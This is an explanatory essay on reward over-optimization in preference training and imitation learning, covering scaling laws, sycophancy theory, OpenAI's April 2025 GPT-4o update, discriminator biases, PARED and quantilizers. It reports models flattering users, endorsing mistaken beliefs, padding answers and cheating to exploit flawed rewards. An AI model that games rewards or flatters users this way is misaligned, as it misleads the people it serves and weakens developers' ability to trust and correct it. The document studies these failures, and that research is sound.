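Removing bad outputs makes a model safer. If doctors tell 1% of patients to stop a drug they need, nobody benefits from a model that keeps this advice for variety. Most of the wrong programs that disappeared in the HumanEval test were also not worth keeping.

Losing a minority's judgement can be dangerous. If 20% of doctors want to ask whether a headache came on suddenly, they may be the ones who have seen a brain haemorrhage. A policy that drops the question makes a serious omission. On contested social questions, the Think line of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their measures which views disappeared, or whether the remaining contradictions reflect different opinions or incoherence.

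Uniform answers also make errors harder to catch. If three doctors each independently give unsafe advice 5% of the time, at least two of them will be wrong about the same patient only 0.7% of the time. Three near-identical answers from one model are wrong together about 5% of the time, so asking again provides almost no protection. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For every model, the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than the model's single best guess, because its answers tended to repeat the same misconception.

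However, random variety is not a good substitute for judgement. If doctors question half their patients because those patients have worrying symptoms, a model that questions a random half will match the doctors' overall frequency but miss many of the patients who needed questioning. A useful test would have doctors discard any model answers they consider unacceptable, then check whether the remaining answers vary between patients as the doctors' own answers do.

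## How each kind of reward is exploited

Every learned reward scores some outputs too highly, and reinforcement learning reinforces these as readily as outputs that deserve their scores. Concentrating on the highest-scoring answers does the most harm when those scores are wrong. When the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls, researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

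### Over-optimizing a preference model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by replacing the human raters with a reward model, a design that Wolf and colleagues later used. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, and optimized a policy's answers against each proxy. They treated the gold model's score as the answers' true quality.

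They optimized in two ways, with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning (PPO) without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. If d is the square root of KL(policy‖initial policy), the curves that fitted best were

gain from best-of-N = d · (a − b · d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d · (a − b · ln d).

The number a describes the early gains, b describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode them, and both depend on the method and the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-N reaches its largest gain at d = 2 and has lost all of it by d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 150 answers per question. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

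Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty only made the policy stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

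The gold score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers. Random error can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality itself, quality still rises by half as much as the score. In Gao and colleagues' example of systematic error, the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping, like the frozen discriminator in the earlier example of 150-word replies.

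They also used the reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit of refitting. If a developer divides training into k rounds and fits a new proxy for each, the final gold score should rise by b · d · ln k, or about 1.4 · b · d for four rounds. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, but Wolf and colleagues later ran an experiment and also found less over-optimization with each round.

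Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the objective didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

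### How far the comparisons allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how over-optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws lies, on average, at most σ · √(2 ln n) above the mean, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. From this they prove that

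gain in true quality ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The maximum gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. In the most favourable case (p = 1), the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by 37%. The formula also suggests stopping optimization at a K that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, about 7 for the smaller data set and 13 for the larger one. Past that point the theorem rules out further gains, but whether quality falls depends on the proxy's errors.

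The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then recorded the highest gold score each achieved with best-of-N sampling, for N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a curve proportional to M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels.

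Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so their result still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning. A more basic limit is that both their experiments and those of Gao and colleagues treat the gold model as right by definition, so neither can measure what happens when the people who supply the comparisons are wrong.

### Sycophancy

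Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is the best-studied fault that raters can pass on in this way. Shapira and colleagues derived exactly when RLHF increases it. For a single question, the change in how often the policy agrees with the user is

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z.

Here g is 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, r is the learned reward, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The covariance is over the reference policy's replies, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same replies. Sycophancy increases exactly when this covariance is positive. The same equation holds for any other behaviour g could mark, such as overconfidence.

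For example, a patient writes that antibiotics will cure a cold. The reference policy agrees 20% of the time and corrects the patient otherwise. If every agreeing reply gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, the best policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

When β is large, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean gap. When β is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose corrections score 0, 99% of agreeing replies score −0.2, and the remaining 1% score +2. Agreeing replies then score worse on average, and at β = 1 the policy's rate of agreement falls from 20% to 18%. At β = 0.1 it rises to almost 100%, because the policy gives the rare high-scoring reply nearly every time. A developer who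 checked only average rewards would wrongly expect agreement to fall in both cases.

Raters' bias towards agreement enters the reward through comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward gap between the two replies equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. For example, if it wins 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten but only 1% of the time against the tenth, an unusually good one, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average. When no set of rewards fits the raters' choices exactly, their bias is guaranteed to carry over into the reward only if it is larger than the reward model's typical error on these pairs.

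Raters may prefer replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues offer this as an untested conjecture.

One study measured how often reward models favour sycophancy by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, such as a wrong answer the user believes. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy when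 the reward favours correction, which it did on most of these questions.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that endorse a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops the rate of such replies from rising. In the example where agreement always scores 0.5 higher, that penalty is 0.5. The policy then returns to its original 20% rate of agreement, so one reply in five still tells the patient the wrong thing. The method also needs a detector that identifies both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

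### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

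The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

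The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. Someone who enjoys flattery clicks thumbs-up in both training and the trial. The people clicking had also written the questions, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the buttons contributed.

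### Rewards that favour staying alive or ending early

Some exploits of a discriminator's reward come from the formula that turns its output D into a reward, not from what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's version, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, and another common choice, ln D, is always negative. In control tasks, an episode can end when the robot reaches its goal or falls over, and every reward after that is implicitly zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a positive reward therefore gives the policy an incentive to prolong the episode, while a negative reward gives it an incentive to end the episode.

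In their example, a demonstrator goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The policy goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. A perfect discriminator trained on these two routes gives the following rewards.

| Move | D | −ln(1 − D) | ln(D/(1 − D)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Midpoint back to start | 0 | 0 | extremely negative |
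| Midpoint to goal | 2/3 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

With GAIL's reward and no discounting, the demonstrator's route earns 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, while the detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48. The backward move earns 0 because the discriminator correctly identifies it as one the demonstrator never makes, but the policy still gains by making it because it can then collect the reward for the first move again.

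The negative reward causes the opposite problem, because the policy can score higher by ending the episode early. If a task takes ten steps and the policy matches the demonstrator at each one, D is 1/2 throughout and the total reward is 10 · ln(1/2), or −6.9. If the policy instead ends the episode by jumping into a pit on the first step, its total is ln(0.05), or −3.0, even with a D of only 0.05.

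Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by using an untrained discriminator that output 1/2 for everything, so GAIL's formula gave a fixed reward of 0.69 at every step. On the simulated hopper, which has to avoid falling, the policy reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's success on tasks of this kind may therefore come from the sign of its reward. On two tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same formula failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, which worked on the arm tasks.

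Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, recommend using the log-odds, ln D − ln(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. In the three-state example, the log-odds penalize the backward move so heavily that the detour no longer yields extra reward. They tested the different rewards on small grid worlds, in three of which an episode could also end in failure. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes.

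| Task | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | Learned end-state reward | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlock a door, then reach the goal | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door before the blue one | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach the goal without touching lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The learned end-state reward did badly when an episode could end in more than one way. Jena and colleagues argue that it rewards the policy for ending the episode, whether in success or failure. The log-odds reward did best, although its lead over ln D on the red-door task is too small to be meaningful.

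The log-odds are still biased early in training, though. Kostrikov and colleagues note that an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from the demonstrator, so nearly all its rewards are negative and it learns to end episodes quickly. Jena and colleagues' proof avoids this by assuming a discriminator that always rewards the demonstrator's action, and they tested only tasks with a goal to reach. The log-odds probably still need a learned reward for the end state in tasks like hopping, where the aim is to keep going.

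In text generation, the episode ends when the model finishes its answer, so a positive reward for every token would encourage padding and a negative one would encourage curt replies. Methods such as RARO and GAD mostly avoid this by giving each complete answer a single reward and comparing that reward with those of other answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every answer's reward makes no difference.

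### Discriminators that learn irrelevant differences

A discriminator can also distinguish the policy from the demonstrator by features unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. Early in training, the discriminator can tell the two apart by whether the arm is doing the task correctly. As the policy improves, that difference disappears and only irrelevant ones remain, so the reward can become less informative.

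In one experiment, a robot arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator learned where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations and classified any other arrangement as coming from the policy. It scored demonstrations from its training set close to 1, but scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5. The policy learned much better when the researchers started its episodes from the demonstrated arrangements. General remedies did not solve the problem. Spectral normalization helped slightly, but the policy still failed when extra blocks were present. A developer also can't simply make the discriminator less sensitive to position, because it has to use the blocks' positions to judge the lift.

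Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, before the human demonstrator or the policy has done anything. Any difference between the demonstrator's frames and the policy's must therefore be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL trains it to do worse on them. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, while a version of GAIL with several other improvements scored about 30. TRAIL also worked when the researchers changed the colour of the demonstrator's gripper.

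The policy could not choose where the blocks started, so it could not exploit this fault, and the main harm was a useless reward. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that a policy that controls the irrelevant feature can instead converge on behaviour that isn't meaningful. In text, the model controls almost every feature, so it can earn reward by copying its demonstrators' style. TRAIL's remedy is also harder to apply to text, because the opening words of a medical reply are already part of the advice.

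### PARED: a discriminator with eight named features

One way to keep a discriminator from using irrelevant features is to choose its inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five automatically identified topics, and the length. A separate language model, Gemma 3 27B, gives the two scores. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can read its weights. The reward is ln D. Throughout training, the method, called PARED, refits the discriminator on a mixture of old and recent answers.

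The demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, for 4,000 demonstrations in total. One policy served both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. If its choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped, the comparison counted as a tie.

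Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with SFT, DPO, and direct training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The last comparison is the most useful here because both methods use the same two scores, but direct training maximizes them while PARED rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations on them. The table gives the share of untied comparisons that each model won against its original version.

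| Method | Qwen2.5, 3B | Gemma 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Maximizing the scores | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then maximizing the scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED after SFT did best, and maximizing the scores after SFT did worse than SFT alone, as supporters of matching would expect. For Gemma, maximizing the scores beat PARED by a wide margin from either starting point, so whether it was better to match a score or maximize it depended on the model. PARED's lead over DPO on Qwen is also fairly small for 800 comparisons. PARED was more useful when demonstrations were scarce. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons on Qwen, and adding PARED raised this to 65.5%.

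In the experiment on length, the researchers trained the Qwen model, after SFT, against a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze. The discriminator's weights favoured longer answers for both audiences. Over the run, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random demonstration above a random answer from the policy, fell to 0.076. In about 92% of pairs, it therefore rated the policy's answer as more like GPT-5.1's than the demonstration GPT-5.1 had written.

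With refitting, the average length ended at 648 tokens and the AUC was about 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The refitted version won 85.8% of its comparisons with the original model, and the frozen version won 58.1%. Ye and colleagues had found the same runaway length with GAD's frozen discriminator, but with PARED the cause can also be seen in the readable weights. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and refitted versions performed almost equally well, at 83.7% and 84.6%. Removing length worked about as well as refitting, but a developer would have to know in advance which feature to remove. The frozen discriminator also did not cause runaway length when the model had not gone through SFT first.

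An AUC near 0.5 can be misleading. Over the refitted run, a direct measure of the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' features roughly tripled, even though the discriminator could still barely separate them. The policy's answers won more comparisons while becoming less like the demonstrations overall, so some of the gain may reflect a single judge's preferences, which could include a preference for slightly longer answers.

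### Does a refitted discriminator stop exploitation?

As in the earlier example of sympathetic openings, a refitted discriminator is supposed to stop rewarding a trick once it becomes common, while a frozen preference model keeps rewarding it. In the antibiotics example, suppose a preference model scores agreeing with a mistaken patient 0.5 higher than correcting them, and the doctors who wrote the demonstrations agree with mistaken patients 20% of the time. The table shows how much more reward an agreeing reply gets than a correcting one under each method, assuming a perfect discriminator.

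| How often the policy agrees | Frozen preference model | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | +1.56 |
| 20% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.39 |
| 90% | +0.5 | −3.58 |

The experiments with PARED and GAD support this for length, which is easy to detect, but provide less evidence about faults that the discriminator can't detect. PARED's discriminator receives only a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another model, so if that model misses an invented drug in a reply, the discriminator does too. Refitting discourages the policy from scoring higher on helpfulness than the demonstrations do, but not from reaching their usual score with answers that only look helpful. PARED therefore inherits the scoring model's weaknesses, much as RLHF inherits those of a preference model.

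A discriminator can also receive the right feature but be too simple to use it. PARED's logistic regression can't separate two sets of answers that have the same averages for the features, their squares and their products. If doctors' replies vary smoothly around 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, a policy that writes exactly 400 or 600 words, equally often, has the same average and spread. On length alone, this discriminator would do no better than guessing. A more powerful discriminator would tell the two apart, but it would also be more likely to learn irrelevant details, as Żołna and colleagues' did with the blocks. Even a perfect discriminator doesn't remove the incentive to loop in Kostrikov and colleagues' example, because that incentive comes from the reward formula.

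Even a discriminator that works as intended can reward the policy for copying faults in the demonstrations. In the first row of the table, the policy agrees with mistaken patients less often than the doctors do, and the discriminator rewards agreement three times as strongly as the biased preference model does. Training would make this policy more sycophantic until it agreed as often as the doctors, 20% of the time. In the Countdown-Code test, VARL's policy cheated less often than its demonstrations, but it also had a verifier's reward. There is no reason to expect that result from matching the demonstrations alone.

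Refitting a preference model has a similar limit. If the new raters also like agreement, the refitted model will still favour it. Which method produces more sycophancy therefore depends on who supplies the data. Doctors who write advice may correct patients more readily than patients reward being corrected, which would make the doctors' demonstrations a better source than the patients' ratings. But tired doctors who give in to patients' requests would be a worse source than careful raters with time to check the facts.

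## When is matching a reference distribution safer?

The safety argument for matching is that if the demonstrators almost never do a harmful thing, a good copy of them will almost never do it either, and nobody has to list the harmful things in advance. For example, even a tired doctor who gives in to a patient's request for antibiotics will almost never recommend a lethal dose of anything. Paul Christiano describes this appeal in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, though he goes on to reject the approach. He writes that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

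### How close the copy has to be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If the distance between the doctors and the model is *e*, then for every kind of harm

model's rate of harm ≤ doctors' rate of harm + *e*.

Suppose doctors give seriously dangerous advice in one reply out of 10,000. Even at a distance of 0.01, the bound allows a model to give dangerous advice in 1.01% of replies, about a hundred times as often as the doctors. To guarantee no more than twice the doctors' rate, *e* has to be no larger than that rate, 0.0001, so rarer harms require a closer match.

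A discriminator can't realistically confirm a match that tight. Given equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best possible discriminator is right (1 + *e*)/2 of the time, which is 50.005% when *e* is 0.0001. Distinguishing that from guessing would take at least a hundred million labelled answers. Existing copies match far less closely. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's in about 90% of pairs, which is possible only if *e* averages at least 0.55.

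The bound describes the worst case, in which all of the mismatch is harmful. Most of the differences between GPT-5-Chat and its students probably had nothing to do with harm. But at a distance of 0.55, someone still has to check for each harm separately, and matching was attractive because it would have made those checks unnecessary.

### What 4,000 demonstrations show about rare harm

PARED used 4,000 demonstrations. If the demonstrators do something harmful once in 10,000 replies, a set of this size has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. If the set contains exactly one, the apparent rate is 2.5 times too high. At 95% confidence, a set of 4,000 with no harmful replies rules out only rates above about 7.5 in 10,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 demonstrations with no harmful replies.

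SFT also does little to remove a harm that the demonstrators never commit. Suppose the doctors never give a certain dangerous reply, and a model gives it 1% of the time but otherwise matches the doctors' proportions exactly. The forward KL divergence, which SFT reduces, is then only 0.01, because it is averaged over the doctors' replies, none of which is dangerous. A discriminator trained on the model's own answers can penalize the dangerous reply directly, if the model produces it often enough during training.

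Preference comparisons have an advantage with rare harms because a developer doesn't have to wait for one to occur. Someone can write a dangerous reply and ask doctors to compare it with a safe one. A discriminator can also learn from constructed examples, as R-AIRL's did from expert reasoning with inserted errors, but then somebody has to think of the harms, which a discriminator otherwise doesn't require.

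### Limits on optimization

A developer may want a model that does better than the doctors without moving far from what they do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent for this purpose called a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q*, instead of always taking the best. With *q* = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A harm that doctors do once in 10,000 replies then happens at most once in 1,000, however wrong the ranking is. Taylor also showed that the expected harm from relying on this quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution.

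Best-of-N sampling offers a similar guarantee. It can return a harmful reply only if at least one of the N samples is harmful, so choosing among ten samples can increase the rate of harmful replies at most tenfold.

Other limits on distance from a base distribution are much looser. The table below gives the highest probability a policy could assign to a 1-in-10,000 event under each limit, when the limit is just high enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the policy's average density ratio relative to the base distribution, minus 1.

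| What the developer limits | Limit | Highest chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 3% |
| KL divergence | ln 10, or 2.3 | 32% |
| Total variation distance | 0.9 | 90% |

Total variation is the loosest limit because moving 1% of the probability to an output that doctors never give adds no more distance than moving it to a common one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of someone trustworthy.

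KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can make a single output far more likely than the reference distribution does while keeping the divergence modest. A limit of ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), lets the policy always produce an output that has a 1-in-10,000 chance under the reference. That limit is within the range where Aouad and colleagues' formula suggested stopping optimization.

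A policy trained with a KL penalty approaches these extremes only if the harmful output earns a higher reward than other replies. If all other replies score the same, a reply with a 1-in-10,000 chance under the reference policy becomes as likely as the rest combined once its reward is higher by β · ln 10,000, which is 9.2 at β = 1 but only 0.92 at β = 0.1. When the reward correctly scores the harm low, the policy becomes safer than its demonstrators, as in the earlier example of advice to stop a prescribed drug. Limits on optimization therefore matter for harms that the reward fails to penalize.

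How much to limit optimization depends on what the reward could be missing. *When to use quantilization* considers a reward that leaves something out and demonstrators whose behaviour is acceptable on average. If the omitted losses can be huge but the omitted gains can't, quantilizing gives the best guarantee and full optimization gives none. If the losses are bounded, full optimization may be better. If both can be huge, only imitation offers a guarantee, because the demonstrators' good average may depend on rare benefits that a quantilizer would drop. For example, doctors might ask a question that saves one patient in 10,000, which might outweigh the harm from their occasional mistakes. If the reward gives no credit for the question, a quantilizer could stop asking it and also make the mistakes ten times as often.

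Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition also weakens the guarantee for a language model. If the model quantilizes each of four steps separately, with a density ratio of up to 10 at each step, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach 10,000, and a sequence with a 1-in-10,000 chance under the reference distribution can become certain. The limit on the ratio has to cover whole answers, or whole conversations if the harm can build up over several turns.

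### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward occasionally contains a very large error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *t* grows. They proved that some policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy.

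Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward or more, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 10 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats, and 99.999% of its answers are unchanged. If the chance of an error above *t* were exp(−*t*), gaining 10 points in either way would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

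Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for unusually high-scoring strings and found little to exploit. A policy that gave the best string in 1% of its replies would have diverged from the chat model by 13 nats and raised its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors.

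Optimizing a reward with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues had observed quality falling as optimization continued, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality. Their result rules out one disastrous kind of over-optimization for light-tailed rewards, but ordinary over-optimization can still happen.

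An ideal discriminator avoids the heavy-tail problem because its log-odds have a light upper tail. Its odds equal the density ratio of demonstrations to the reference policy's answers. This ratio averages at most 1 over those answers, so at most a share exp(−*t*) of them can have log-odds above *t*. A preference score has no such guarantee unless the developer bounds it. A real discriminator also lacks the guarantee, because its log-odds can contain errors of any size.

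### Rewards that are accurate until a policy optimizes them

Even a bounded reward with a tiny average error can badly distort a policy. Suppose 10,000 replies are equally likely and equally good, and a reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.001, but the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the overrated reply 69% of the time.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this possibility into a definition. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy had. They proved that

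true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − *r*²) · χ² ) ),

where *r* is the correlation and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy.

For a 0.1-quantilizer that answers single questions, χ² is 9. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, picking from the top tenth raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of about half a standard deviation if the correlation *r* is 0.9, but does not guarantee any gain if *r* is 0.8. A developer can't calculate *r* without knowing the true reward, but could estimate it by having experts carefully grade a sample of the base policy's answers.

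Computing a complex policy's occupancy measure directly is rarely possible, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a discriminator that compares the policy's states and actions with the base policy's. The policy receives the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to that ratio, and training alternates between the policy and the discriminator. Unlike GAIL, which uses the discriminator to define the goal, this method uses it to limit how the policy pursues a separate reward.

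They tested the method in simulations with a known true reward. The table gives the true reward of each policy, with higher numbers better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
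| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. An action-level KL penalty therefore stays small, but the drift changes the occupancy measure, which includes glucose levels.

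These results probably overstate how well every kind of penalty works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure. They also tested RLHF, using a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. A chatbot's whole answer counts as one action in this setup, so using the occupancy measure makes no difference, and the test compared only the choice of divergence. The χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

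### Situations without demonstrations

A penalty for leaving the reference policy protects people only if that policy is trustworthy. In practice it is a model that imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. If the imitator is trained on doctors, training makes KL(doctors‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy‖doctors). For example, if doctors never recommend a certain drug but the imitator and the policy both recommend it in 1% of replies, the first two divergences can be about 0.01 and zero while the third is infinite.

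The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations. An imitator that accounts for its uncertainty has to give some probability to actions the doctors would never take, because nothing in the records rules them out. Simple patterns of behaviour get more of this probability than complicated ones. Sampling from the imitator rarely produces these actions, but reinforcement learning can find any that score well and make them common.

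Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. They proved that after any event without precedent in the data, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. How far the policy must diverge depends on how long a description the event and the reward need, not on how many demonstrations the imitator has learned from. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they appear in it, and these events run out extremely slowly.

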